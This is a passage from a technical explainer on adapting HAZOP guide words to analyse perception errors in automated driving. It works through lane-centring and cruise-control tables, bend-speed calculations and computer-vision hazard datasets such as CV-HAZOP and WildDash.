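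In another of their examples, a Tesla's screen showed a cloud formation as a truck crossing the road. Molloy and McDermid file this under "as well as" and call it pareidolia, the tendency to see familiar patterns that aren't there. Later in the paper they put pareidolia under misclassification, which would make it "other than". The cloud and moon errors are much the same, since in both the network mistakes something in the sky for something on the road. A team should file them under the same guide word, and "as well as" seems the better choice.

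They consider the cloud unlikely to be hazardous because the false truck will disappear as the car moves on. The hazard depends on how soon it disappears and what the planner does before then. Half a second of braking at 6 m/s² slows a car by 3 m/s, or about 7 mph, which could surprise a driver close behind.

### Could the list be shorter?

By Molloy and McDermid's definitions, "no", "less" and "part of" are false negatives, and "more" and "as well as" are false positives. They accept that the words overlap and suggest that experience might allow analysts to use just "false negative" and "false positive" instead, perhaps keeping "more" and "less" for counting errors. Replacing all five words with those two terms would shorten the list from ten to seven.

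This would save time, and the aircraft team's preference for six prompts gives it some support. But Pumfrey concluded from the same study that guide words matter most as discussion starters. Two words with overlapping definitions can still lead people to different ideas. For example, "part of" could make someone think of a trailer when "false negative" would not.

Pumfrey also distinguishes the deviations a system can have from those the guide words suggest to the team. The team loses a few minutes if two words suggest the same deviation, but it may never examine a possible deviation that no word suggests. Overlaps are therefore less serious than gaps, at least until the list becomes so long that people stop paying attention.

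A stronger objection is that "false negative" and "false positive" don't suit quantities. If the world model places a lorry at 48 metres when it is at 40, neither term applies, because the lorry is real and was detected. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes another list for perception that avoids this problem: "no", "non-existent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". But that list has no word for late or intermittent detection. The same guidance notes that little advice exists on how to interpret guide words for autonomous driving.

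It may be better to keep all ten words and apply each only where it makes sense. Crawley recommends a table of sensible combinations for chemical plants, and a version for perception might look like this:

| What the parameter describes | Guide words to apply |
| --- | --- |
| Whether an object exists | No, as well as, late, intermittent |
| How many objects there are | More, less |
| The extent of an object or area | Part of, as well as |
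| The class of an object | Other than, intermittent |
| A quantity, such as distance or speed | No, more, less, reverse, late, intermittent |
| A response, such as a brake command | No, early, late, intermittent |

With one parameter of each type, a team would examine 20 combinations instead of 60 and lose few useful prompts. The table would also remove some of the overlaps between guide words. For instance, "part of" would apply only to extent, so it could no longer mean the same as "no".

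### Do "before" and "after" matter?

Molloy and McDermid leave out the guide words "before" and "after". They note that radar and lidar signals can arrive in the wrong order when some bounce off other surfaces on the way, but they set this aside "for now" because they are interested in what the world model contains, not the order in which the system identified it.

The order in which measurements arrive can still change what the world model contains. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 50 metres away and the gap is closing at 20 m/s. The camera captures a frame at time zero, and the software takes 150 milliseconds to process it. The radar measures the gap 50 milliseconds later, when it is 49 metres, but this result takes only 50 milliseconds to process. The radar's 49 metres therefore arrives 50 milliseconds before the camera's 50 metres. If the tracker uses these arrival times instead of the capture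 times, the gap appears to be opening at 20 m/s.

At the boundary where Molloy and McDermid place their analysis, this error is a "reverse" and the mixed-up order is its cause, so they could argue that the list already covers it. Pumfrey provides some support for this view. In a study of two missile launchers that exchanged messages to avoid firing at the same time, he found that omission and commission were enough to describe any corrupted sequence. For example, if two messages are swapped, one is missing from its proper place and another is present where it shouldn't be.

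But a list of guide words can cover a failure without prompting anyone to think of it. Molloy and McDermid kept "intermittent" for this reason, even though "no" could cover it. The same reasoning favours "before" and "after" for trackers and for networks with memory, whose output depends on earlier frames. For example, a pedestrian might walk behind a parked van and stay there. A network that processes those frames in the wrong order could lose track of the pedestrian and treat them as having left.

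Sometimes the planner needs to know the order of events. At an all-way stop in the United States, the driver who arrives first generally goes first. If the world model records the ego vehicle as arriving before another car when it arrived after, the planner may pull out in front of that car, even though every position and speed is correct. "Before" and "after" are the natural prompts for this deviation, so it would make sense to restore them only for the few parameters where order matters.

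### Failures without a clear prompt

None of the ten guide words refers to confidence. A network can find a pedestrian in the right place at the right time but assign a confidence score far too high for the evidence. Molloy and McDermid discuss three sources of uncertainty in a learned component, but they don't turn any of them into a guide word. The sources are how well the trained model fits, how good the input data are, and whether the system is using the model within its intended scope. Snow on a camera would mainly affect the quality of the input data, while a network trained on motorways and used in a city would be outside its scope.

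A team can fill this gap by treating confidence as a parameter, so that "more" means the system is overconfident. Testers can measure overconfidence by grouping boxes with similar scores and checking how many are correct. If only 850 of 1,000 boxes with scores near 93% contain a pedestrian, the scores are about 8 percentage points too high.

Overconfidence can also cause errors when software combines sensor measurements. Software often weights each measurement by one over its variance, the square of its expected error. Suppose the camera puts a lorry at 60 metres and the radar puts it at 50, which is correct. If the software assumes an error of 1 metre for both, it weights them equally and estimates 55 metres. If the camera's real error is typically 5 metres, its weight should be only 1/25 of the radar's, which gives an estimate of about 50.4 metres. Overconfidence in the camera therefore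 increases the error from about 0.4 metres to 5 metres, which uses up the whole safety margin in the earlier lorry example.

Pumfrey found that detectability applies to missing and late information as well as wrong values, so he recommends that a SHARD analysis include a separate column for how the system could detect each deviation and protect against it. Molloy and McDermid didn't adopt this column, but it would be useful in a perception analysis because it would show which errors the software cannot detect, including a wrong label with a high confidence score.

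The guide words also don't prompt a team to look for errors that several sensors share. Molloy and McDermid analyse each type of sensor separately because each can fail in its own way, and they suggest that one sensor can then make up for another's weaknesses. This works less well when the same conditions affect both. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. But if heavy spray hides 1 pedestrian in 1,000 from both sensors, and each still misses 1 in 100 overall, both miss the same pedestrian almost 11 times as often, even if their other misses are independent.

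Molloy and McDermid recognise that perception systems may have many such common failures, but leave them for further study. Until then, a team could apply "no" to the fused picture as well as to each sensor, and ask what shared cause might make every sensor miss the same object.

The guide words can describe the effects of deliberate attacks quite well. Someone could put stickers on a stop sign so that the network misses it ("no") or labels it as a speed limit sign ("other than"), or project an image of a pedestrian onto the road ("as well as"). However, the causes in Molloy and McDermid's worked examples include malfunctions, misinterpreted data and environmental conditions, but not attackers.

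A team could therefore find the right deviation and still underestimate the danger. An error that is rare in ordinary driving may seem tolerable, but an attacker can deliberately cause it at a blind junction. For each deviation, the team should ask whether someone could cause it on purpose. If so, the team shouldn't dismiss it for being rare in ordinary driving.

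## What does the analysis of one driving function look like from start to finish?

Molloy and McDermid try out their guide words on four driving functions. Their fullest example is lane centring with a camera, which has six parameters and 26 deviations. The team starts from a list of vehicle-level hazards, describes a driving scenario, breaks the function into parts and then fills in a table.

### Where the list of hazards comes from

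Molloy and McDermid leave the list of hazards to separate guidance from York. The current version of that guidance is Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026). *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2016), from a German project, gives a small example of how a team can produce such a list. The paper covers an unmanned truck that follows a leading vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway and protects road workers from crashes.

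They first drew a graph showing how the truck's skills depend on one another. For example, selecting the relevant object depends on perceiving objects and on perceiving the edges of the hard shoulder. They then used different guide words for perception, planning and action. The impossible turn rate in the table is their example, and the other two are illustrations.

| Kind of skill | Guide words | Example of a malfunction |
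| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | No, nonexistent, erroneous, too large, too small | The estimated speed of an object is too small |
| Planning | Not relevant, relevant (object) not, conflicting, physically not possible | The planned turn rate is physically impossible |
| Action | Absent, wrong, unattended (probably "unintended"), too large, too small | The truck brakes too little |

This produced 37 malfunctions across 16 functions. A malfunction can't hurt anyone without a scene around it, so Bagschik and colleagues combined each one with every scene in a database. A scene specifies the road edges, the curvature, the weather, the traffic, any object on the hard shoulder and the truck's speed. The result was 5,328 events for each of the truck's four operating modes. (They report 145 scenes, but 5,328 is 144 × 37.)

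The database then removed events that were impossible or irrelevant, such as a failure to recognise an object in a scene with no object. In Follow Mode, where the truck stays about 100 metres behind the leading vehicle, 377 events remained, and a team of experts judged 170 of them hazardous. In one hazardous event, the truck drives at 10 km/h towards a person or animal on the hard shoulder, and the software doesn't treat that person or animal as relevant.

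Many of these events lead to the same hazard. "The truck doesn't stop for someone in its path" is one hazard, whether there is turf or a guardrail beside the road.

Bagschik and colleagues deliberately kept the scenes coarse. The weather, for instance, is either within the truck's limits or outside them. ISO 26262 sets a function's required safety level partly by how often the dangerous scene occurs. Splitting rain into ten kinds would make each scene rarer and could lower the required safety level for all of them, even though the total danger is the same.

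They also included scenes that exceed the truck's limits even though nothing malfunctions. But they couldn't prove that their list was complete and knew of no way to measure its completeness. Gaps in the list would affect the perception analysis, because a team is unlikely to trace an error in the world model to a hazard that isn't listed.

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) analysed a generic lane-centring system for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*. The University of York reports that they applied seven guide words to 24 functions and found 113 malfunctions. One of the hazards is that the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane or the road.

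### Describing the scenario

Molloy and McDermid describe each scenario with a nine-part template. They fill it in for lane centring roughly as follows, where an A road is a major British road below motorway standard, often with oncoming traffic and no central barrier.

| Element | What it records | Entry for lane centring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary environment | The type of road | Motorway, A road, urban |
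| Goal in context | What the function should achieve | Detect the driving lane and keep the vehicle in its centre |
| Scope | Restrictions, such as weather | (Blank) |
| Preconditions | What must be true at the start | The vehicle is on a "recognised lined carriageway" |
| Success end condition | The result of correct behaviour | The vehicle adjusts its speed and steering to stay safely in the centre of the lane |
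| Failed end condition | The hazard from the earlier analysis | The vehicle leaves the lane or the carriageway |
| Actors | The systems and people involved | The vehicle's control system |
| Trigger | What starts the scenario | The vehicle is driving along such a carriageway |
| Description | The sequence of actions | Detect the carriageway, then send speed and steering commands; if detection fails, report this to the operator |

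Three of these entries would cause trouble in a real study. The blank scope leaves open whether the function should work in heavy snow. One cause listed later in the tables is weather that hides the lane markings, but without a scope the team can't tell whether this is a failure of the function or a use outside its operational design domain.

The precondition is ambiguous. If "recognised" means the software has recognised the carriageway, a failure to recognise lane markings can't happen in this scenario, even though the table includes it as a deviation. "The road has visible lane markings" would be clearer because it describes the road, not the software.

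The list of actors omits the driver, who has to receive the failure report. Molloy and McDermid describe a Peugeot 508 that left a motorway under driver assistance while the driver sat in the back seat and a water bottle on the steering wheel imitated the pull of his hands. Listing the driver as an actor would give a team reason to ask what happens if nobody responds to the report.

### Breaking the function into parts

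Next, the team breaks the system down into five levels:

- **Service:** a complete feature of the car, such as lane centring.
- **Behavioural capability:** something the service must be able to do, such as control the steering.
- **Function:** the data processing that a capability needs, such as recognising lane markings.
- **Implementation:** the hardware and software that carry out the function, such as a camera-based recogniser.
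- **Data source:** the unit that supplies the data, such as the forward-looking camera.

A function can have several implementations. For example, the car can measure its own speed with a sensor on the drive shaft, with satellite positioning, or from how the camera, radar or lidar view changes as it moves.

Molloy and McDermid work at the boundary between capabilities and functions. This keeps the analysis general enough for many different cars, and they hope manufacturers could share it and extend it for new designs. They compare this with civil aviation, where engineers start from known hazards and add to them. For example, many large airliners have landing-gear wheels that swivel freely, but the Airbus A380 has steerable ones, so engineers have to add landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way to its hazard list.

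The price of this generality is that the team can't name the specific weaknesses of a particular camera or network.

### Filling in the table

The table has nine columns: function, parameter, guide word, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and derived safety requirements. Unlike the refinery study's table, it has no column for existing safeguards or for the person responsible for an action.

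The six parameters are the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, its orientation (called "pose"), the lane's current curvature and the predicted curvature ahead. Molloy and McDermid use 26 of the 60 possible combinations of these parameters with ten guide words. They apply "as well as" and "part of" to the drivable area, "more" and "less" to the lane markings, and "reverse" to the curvature, since a bend can go left or right.

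These are five of their 26 deviations, in shortened form:

| Parameter and guide word | Deviation | Motorway | A road | Urban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivable area, as well as | An area beside the highway counts as drivable | Car drives on the hard shoulder or verge | Car drives on the verge or in a bus or cycle lane | Car drives in a bus or cycle lane or on the pavement |
| Drivable area, part of | Part of the highway doesn't count as drivable | Car uses the wrong lane or stops suddenly | Same | Same |
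| Lane markings, less | The system recognises fewer markings than there are | Car drives across traffic lanes | Car drives across oncoming lanes | Same as A road |
| Lane markings, other than | The system takes other markings for lane markings | Car drives on the hard shoulder | Car drives in a bus or cycle lane | Car drives in a bus or cycle lane or on the pavement |
| Predicted curvature, less | The bend ahead looks gentler than it is | Car enters too fast and drives across traffic lanes | Car enters too fast and crosses oncoming lanes or leaves the road | Same as A road |

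The situation columns are useful because the same error can put different people at risk in different situations. If the system mistakes a line of old paint for a lane marking, the car may end up on a motorway's empty hard shoulder or among cyclists in a city.

Molloy and McDermid don't use these columns consistently. For motorways, they write that a car that recognises too many markings may drive across traffic lanes and cause a collision. A car that recognises no markings may also drive across traffic lanes, but that row lists only confusion and frustration among other drivers as consequences. A team that ranked the rows by severity would put the second one too low. Many of the urban entries are just ditto marks under the A-road entry, and none of the lane-centring entries mentions pedestrians, even where the car drives on the pavement.

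Molloy and McDermid argue that problems that may seem obvious, such as a car leaving its lane because it can't find the markings, still reach cars on the road, even if competent designers could in principle have found them. A row becomes more informative when the team adds numbers, which the published tables don't contain.

Suppose the lane is 3.65 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide, which leaves about 0.9 metres on each side. If the system misjudges the car's orientation by one degree at 30 m/s, the car drifts sideways at about 0.5 m/s. It reaches the lane marking in less than two seconds unless the position estimate leads to a correction.

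### A misread bend in numbers

Curvature appears twice in the lane-centring tables because the system uses the current curvature to set the steering angle and the predicted curvature to set the speed at which the car enters a bend.

Curvature is 1/r, where r is the radius of the bend. The sideways acceleration is a = v²/r, so the highest permitted speed is

v = √(maximum acceleration × r)

A sideways acceleration limit of 3 m/s² allows 30 m/s on a bend with a radius of 300 metres. If the system reads the curvature 20% too low, it estimates a radius of 375 metres and allows about 33.5 m/s. The real sideways acceleration at that speed is 3.75 m/s², a quarter above the limit. If the curvature reading is too low by a fraction e, the real acceleration is the limit divided by (1 − e).

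| Curvature reading | Permitted speed | Real sideways acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 30.0 m/s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 10% too low | 31.6 m/s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 20% too low | 33.5 m/s | 3.75 m/s² |
| 25% too low | 34.6 m/s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 40% too low | 38.7 m/s | 5.0 m/s² |

An acceleration of 3.75 m/s² wouldn't normally make a car skid, since tyres on a dry road can usually provide about twice that. The danger may come from the system's limit on lateral acceleration. Molloy and McDermid describe the car as "saturating maximum lateral acceleration", which means that it has reached this limit. If the limit is 3 m/s² and the car is travelling at 33.5 m/s, it follows a curve with a radius of 375 metres on a bend with a radius of 300 metres. Its lateral acceleration is 0.75 m/s² too low for the bend, so it drifts outwards. With 0.9 metres to spare, it reaches the lane marking after about 1.6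 seconds.

Whether the car reaches 33.5 m/s depends on the road. The speed limit on British motorways is 70 mph, or 31.3 m/s. If the system obeys it, the sideways acceleration on this bend can't exceed about 3.3 m/s², however badly the system misreads the curvature. On an A road with a 60 mph limit and a bend with a 100-metre radius, the correct speed is 17.3 m/s (39 mph), and underestimating the curvature by 20% raises it to 19.4 m/s (43 mph). Both speeds are below the limit, so obeying it doesn't stop the car from taking the bend too fast. The situation column should therefore include speed limits and typical bends as well as the type of road.

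The speed entry also seems inconsistent with the breakdown into services. Molloy and McDermid classify lane centring as a Level 1 service, which they define as controlling either steering or acceleration, but in the predicted-curvature rows it controls both. Perhaps cruise control changes the speed using lane centring's estimate of the bend, but then the table should name cruise control as the function at risk.

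### Which limit applies?

Molloy and McDermid give two different sets of limits for sideways acceleration, and cite UN Regulation 79, the international rules for steering equipment, for both. The first is 3 m/s² in normal operation and 5 m/s² in an emergency manoeuvre. The second, on the next page, is 3 m/s², though a manufacturer may permit up to 4 m/s².

The history of the regulation suggests that 3 m/s² was the general limit and 4 m/s² only a proposal. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), an online record of the negotiations, describes a plan to raise the maximum for passenger cars to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 60 km/h. Between 60 and 80 km/h, the maximum would fall steadily to 3 m/s². The higher limit would apply only above 4 °C and without heavy rain. There would have been little reason to propose this if manufacturers could already choose 4 m/s². GlobalAutoRegs also records that the UN working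 party was divided over the idea in 2020 and that the Netherlands opposed a revised version in February 2021.

Even under that proposal, the limit for a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) would have stayed at 3 m/s², so the calculation above uses the right figure. Using 4 m/s² instead would raise the allowed speed on the 300-metre bend to 34.6 m/s, the same speed as with a limit of 3 m/s² and a curvature reading 25% too low.

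The rules have also changed since Molloy and McDermid wrote their paper. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment in force since 22 September 2024 separates the scope of Regulation 79 from that of newer rules on driver assistance. Those newer rules are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. A HAZOP table that contains a legal limit should therefore name the regulation, version and paragraph so that a reviewer can check the limit.

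### The same table for a radar

To show that the method also works for other sensors, Molloy and McDermid apply it to cruise control with a radar. The columns are the same, but the parameters are now the relative speed of the vehicle ahead, its distance, and the ego vehicle's own speed and acceleration. One row looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Function | Adaptive cruise control |
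| Parameter | Distance to the vehicle ahead |
| Guide word | More |
| Deviation | The reported distance is greater than the real one |
| Hazard | The car accepts too high a speed relative to the vehicle ahead |
| Situation | Motorway, A road and urban |
| Consequence | The car gets too close to the vehicle ahead |
| Causes | Malfunctioning radar, misinterpreted radar data, or a value out of range |

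Suppose the system keeps a gap of two seconds, which is 60 metres at 30 m/s. If the radar overstates the distance by 10%, the real gap is about 54.5 metres, or 1.8 seconds. With a 50% overstatement, it is 40 metres, or 1.3 seconds.

The effect of an error can also depend on what cruise control is doing. Molloy and McDermid point out that understating the relative speed of the vehicle ahead has a different effect when the car is pulling away from a standstill than when it is holding a steady speed. They suggest adding a column for the operating mode, which would make their table more like the one for the German truck.

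### Errors in the published tables

The most serious error is in the rows for emergency braking. If the radar overstates the distance to an obstacle, the car brakes too late, as in the earlier lorry example. But the published table lists braking too early and a frustrated driver under "more" distance, and braking too late and a possible collision under "less" distance. The two consequences seem to be swapped. The table for forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an imminent crash, contains the same mistake.

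Molloy and McDermid get the direction right in other entries, such as the cruise-control row above and a later emergency-braking table, which lists overstated distance as a cause of late braking. They may have copied the faulty pattern from the rows for relative speed, where "more" does lead to early braking. Engineers who wrote requirements from the faulty rows might strictly limit understated distances and tolerate overstated ones, which are the errors that cause collisions. A reviewer could catch this by working through one numerical example for each row, or by comparing each parameter's rows with the causes listed for "early" and "late" braking.

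Some smaller slips also look like the result of copying:

- In the row for "less" current curvature, the deviation is that the system reports the curvature as "more than actual", the same words as in the row for "more". The hazard column correctly has the car steering too little.
- In a cruise-control row about missing acceleration data, the consequence is that forward collision warning doesn't work. The row belongs to a different function.
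- In the row for "reverse" predicted curvature, the entries have moved one column to the right. The deviation is in the hazard column, and the hazard is missing.

The last slip makes a gap in the reasoning easy to miss. The consequence in that row is that the car may drive across traffic lanes, but reversing the bend's direction wouldn't change the permitted speed, which depends only on how sharp the bend is. The reversed direction could be dangerous if the system also uses the prediction to prepare its steering, but the table doesn't include that explanation. A reviewer who sees an empty or misplaced hazard should therefore work out the missing step from deviation to consequence, not just move the text back.

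Software could find some of these problems. Aoanan (2021) developed HAZOP+, a more formal version of HAZOP, and compared it with the traditional method on a lane-keeping system. One aim is to let engineers update an analysis when the system changes, without starting again. Software could also check a formal table for empty cells or rows that refer to the wrong function. It would find the swapped braking entries only if someone had also recorded that overstating a distance delays braking.

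Missing guide words are harder to spot than wrong ones. The lane-centring and cruise-control tables omit "early" and "late", though lateness can be dangerous in both functions. If a car enters the 300-metre bend at 30 m/s and keeps going straight, it reaches the lane marking in less than 0.8 seconds. A correct curvature value that arrives a second late is therefore too late to prevent this.

The car needs the predicted curvature well before it reaches the bend. At 60 mph on an A road, a car braking gently at 2 m/s² needs about 105 metres to slow to 17.3 m/s for a bend of 100-metre radius. If the system recognises the bend only 50 metres ahead, the car has to brake at more than 4 m/s². To find gaps like this in the analysis, a reviewer can list every guide word for every parameter and ask the team to justify each combination it left out.

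The same check applies to whole functions. Molloy and McDermid say their appendix includes an analysis of lane departure warning, but it covers only emergency braking and collision warning.

They also leave out the column for derived safety requirements and discuss a few examples in the text instead. Without that column, readers can't tell which rows led to a design change and which the team considered harmless. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) includes the study's HAZOP results, so readers can compare them with the requirements in the main report.

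The causes are the least informative part of the tables. "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" and "camera data value is out of range" appear in all 26 lane-centring rows, so they can't help a team decide what to fix. The first could refer to worn paint, low sun, too few training images or a badly chosen confidence threshold, each of which needs a different remedy.

The listed causes also don't always match the breakdown of the system. In the cruise-control table, the causes of a wrong value for the car's own speed include a malfunctioning radar but not a faulty drive-shaft sensor, although the breakdown lists that sensor as a source of speed data. The table also includes environmental factors that hide lane markings as a cause of errors in the markings but not in curvature, even though a camera typically estimates curvature from the markings, so snow covering them would affect both.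 A reviewer can find such gaps by tracing each piece of data to its source and checking that the causes of an error there also appear in every row that depends on it.

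## Can guide words also find the causes, in the scene, the sensor and the training data?

Molloy and McDermid's guide words help a team think of errors in the information that reaches the planner. To find causes more specific than "incorrect interpretation of camera data", the team has to rely on what its members happen to know.

Other researchers have used prompts to look for the causes of perception errors. CV-HAZOP applies guide words to the scene and the camera, and HILLS applies them to the development of a network and to its layers. Hazard contribution modes sort a learned component's dangerous outputs into four categories without using guide words. The categories point to different causes and remedies.

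### Following the light

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues analysed computer vision as a whole, meaning any software that extracts information from images. They had noticed that algorithms with high benchmark scores often did poorly in the real world. They could not test every possible image, since the number of possible images has about 740,000 digits even if they are small and greyscale. They wanted a checklist of conditions that are hard for algorithms, as optical illusions are for people, so that testers could look for each one in their test images.

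They call such a condition a "visual hazard". Glare on a parked van is a visual hazard even if the van is nowhere near the car's path, so the term doesn't mean a hazard in the sense of a vehicle leaving its lane. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023), a thesis that collects this line of work, explains that most visual hazards reduce the quality of the sensor data. In a HAZOP table for a car, visual hazards would go in the causes column.

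The analysis follows information on its way to the algorithm. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, bounces off objects and enters a camera, which turns it into digital data. Information can get lost or distorted at every step. Zendel and colleagues divided this path into seven locations: the light sources, the medium, the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, which for the medium are transparency, colour spectrum, texture, particles and wave properties such as polarisation.

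They used the seven basic guide words and added ten for space and time, counting pairs such as "close/remote" as one. "Spatial periodic", for example, prompts the team to think of repeating patterns, such as a row of identical fence posts that an algorithm could confuse with one another. The list also includes "before/after", which Molloy and McDermid later dropped. It covers timing errors such as a flash that fires after the camera has finished its exposure.

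With 52 parameters and 17 guide words, there were 884 combinations to examine. At least three of the authors covered each location, and the contributors compared and discussed their results afterwards. Some combinations had no meaning and others had several. The work took a year and produced 947 entries. These four are from a later version for cameras that work in pairs, slightly reworded:

| Location, guide word, parameter | Meaning | What to look for in an image |
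| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium, less, transparency | The air is less clear than expected | Fog or haze that hides distant objects more than near ones |
| Object, no, reflectance | The object reflects no light | A very dark object without texture or shading in a well-lit scene |
| Object, as well as, reflectance | The surface is both shiny and dull | A large patch of glare that covers the same area in both cameras' images |
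| Observer, faster, position | The camera moves too fast | Visible motion blur |

A team explaining a missed lane marking could get several specific causes from this list, such as fog, glare from wet paint and motion blur. A pedestrian in dark clothes is close to the second entry. These causes are easier to test than "incorrect interpretation" because each entry describes an image that someone can take.

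A year is a long time for one analysis, but the list is generic, so other teams can reuse it. Zendel reports that the public version had grown to 1,470 entries by 2022.

### Do the listed conditions cause errors?

Zendel and colleagues tested the checklist on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, a quantity called disparity. The distance is then

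distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras / disparity

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a lorry 33 metres away has a disparity of about 15 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points and finds 13 pixels, it estimates the distance as 38 metres. In the earlier lorry example, that error uses up the whole 5-metre safety margin.

Six experts sorted the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to stereo vision and 106 impossible to check from the images alone, which left 289. They then searched three popular test datasets for examples of the remaining entries.

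| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with an identified hazard | Different hazards found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 19 | 34 |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 17 | 57 |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 62 | 76 |

Even KITTI contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Most of those present involved glare, darkness, plain surfaces or one object hiding another. Many effects of fog, multiple light sources and the sensor itself were missing from all three datasets, so a high score on them was little evidence of good performance in such conditions.

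The experts outlined the part of each image that contained the hazard. Zendel and colleagues then ran six stereo algorithms and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 2 pixels. The table gives the error rate inside the outlined areas divided by the error rate for whole images.

| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of absolute differences | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
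| Census matching | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Semi-global matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

Every ratio is above 1, and the average is about 1.6. The result could have been a side effect of scoring small patches instead of whole images, so Zendel and colleagues also scored randomly placed boxes of the same size. Error rates in those boxes were similar to those for whole images. A later statistical test confirmed the overall difference, although for cross-scale cost aggregation alone it wasn't significant at the 5% level.

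The KITTI figures are the least reliable because their ground truth comes from a laser scanner, which also has trouble with reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces. The scanner's data covered 46% of the pixels in whole images but only 37% in the outlined areas. Any test that uses lidar to check a camera could have the same problem, because the ground truth may be missing where the camera is most likely to be wrong.

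The experiment also doesn't show how much the guide words contributed, because the experts had the checklist when they marked the difficult areas and no second group marked them without it. Any experienced engineer might have outlined the glare and the blank walls. The results show that the listed conditions are hard for these algorithms, but not that a HAZOP finds more of them than a good brainstorming session would.

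Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, repeated the exercise with a shorter checklist and more data. They reduced about 750 generic entries to 117 that described precisely what an image must show. In five groups of datasets, they found usable examples of 48 entries and no examples at all of 50. The other 19 probably had only examples that they discarded, for instance because the experts disagreed or the ground truth was missing. The missing conditions included a cracked lens, dried mud on one camera and a cloud of pollen or leaves. Images with hazards were again harder than average for every algorithm. The abstract mentions nine algorithms but the text lists eight, of which only MC-CNN was a neural network trained for the task.

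### From stereo vision to driving scenes

The stereo results are dated, because the six algorithms from 2015 used matching rules written by people. The driving datasets that followed tested trained networks. WildDash, from 2018, consists of dashcam images from around the world, and the task is to label every pixel as road, person, car and so on.

To build WildDash, Zendel and his co-authors started from the CV-HAZOP list but merged the relevant entries into ten groups, including blur, overexposure, particles (such as rain and fog) and problems with the windscreen. They did this partly because they couldn't find enough real images for each entry, and partly because an image often doesn't show what caused a defect, since motion and poor focus can both produce blur. A tester can therefore learn from WildDash that a network performs badly on blurred images, but not whether to change the exposure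 time or the lens.

Each image has a severity rating of "none", "low" or "high" for each group. The score is the mean intersection over union. For one class, such as "person", this is the number of pixels correctly labelled as a person divided by the number that either the network or the ground truth labels as a person. The score is the average over all classes, as a percentage. The impact of a hazard is then

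impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(low, none)

where each word stands for the score on images with that severity. (The formula printed in the paper has "none" and "high" the other way round, but the published impacts fit this version.) These are some of the results for the best of three networks:

| Hazard group | None | Low | High | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
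| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 |
| Altered road surface | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

Overexposure nearly halved the network's score. But the network did better with slight blur than with none, and best on the most altered road surfaces. Neither condition is likely to help a network. The groups contain different scenes, and with only 141 ordinary test images, an easy street or a difficult tunnel can hide the effect of the hazard. Photographing the same street with and without the hazard would be a fairer test.

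The same study provides better evidence about training data, even though CV-HAZOP has no location for it. All three networks had the same design but different training images:

| Training images | Score on WildDash |
| --- | --- |
| Cityscapes: about 3,000 images from German and Swiss cities | 15.4 |
| Mapillary: a similar number from around the world | 27.4 |
| Mapillary: 18,000 images | 29.8 |

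More varied images added 12 points, while six times as many images of the same kind added only 2.4. The Cityscapes network scored 63.8 on Cityscapes itself, so its developers could have thought it was good. Its poor results elsewhere came largely from the choice of training images, and finding this cause did not require looking inside the network.

WildDash 2, published in 2022, has more than 5,000 scenes and a stricter score that also measures whether the network separates individual vehicles and people. Zendel and his co-authors compared a network trained on Mapillary with one trained on both Mapillary and WildDash 2. The table shows how much each hazard lowered each network's score.

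| Hazard group | Mapillary only | Mapillary and WildDash 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered road surface | −46.6% | −21.0% |
| Particles | −30.0% | −14.8% |
| Windscreen dirt, drops or reflections | −28.7% | −26.3% |
| Underexposure | −28.4% | −11.0% |
| Blur | −22.6% | −15.5% |
| Overexposure | −15.7% | −6.7% |

All six effects were statistically significant for the first network, but only the effects of the road surface, the windscreen and underexposure were significant for the second. Training on difficult images at least halved the losses from altered road surfaces, particles and both exposure problems, which suggests that a shortage of such images was part of the cause. It hardly helped with the windscreen, perhaps because training cannot recover what a smear hides. Some of the improvement may also have come about because the second network's extra training images were from the same collection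 as the test images.

Trained networks therefore still had trouble with these conditions in 2022. The results don't show whether the networks in today's cars have the same trouble, since those may be much larger and trained on far more data. A manufacturer could find out by sorting its own test images into the same groups and comparing the scores.

### Adding the development process

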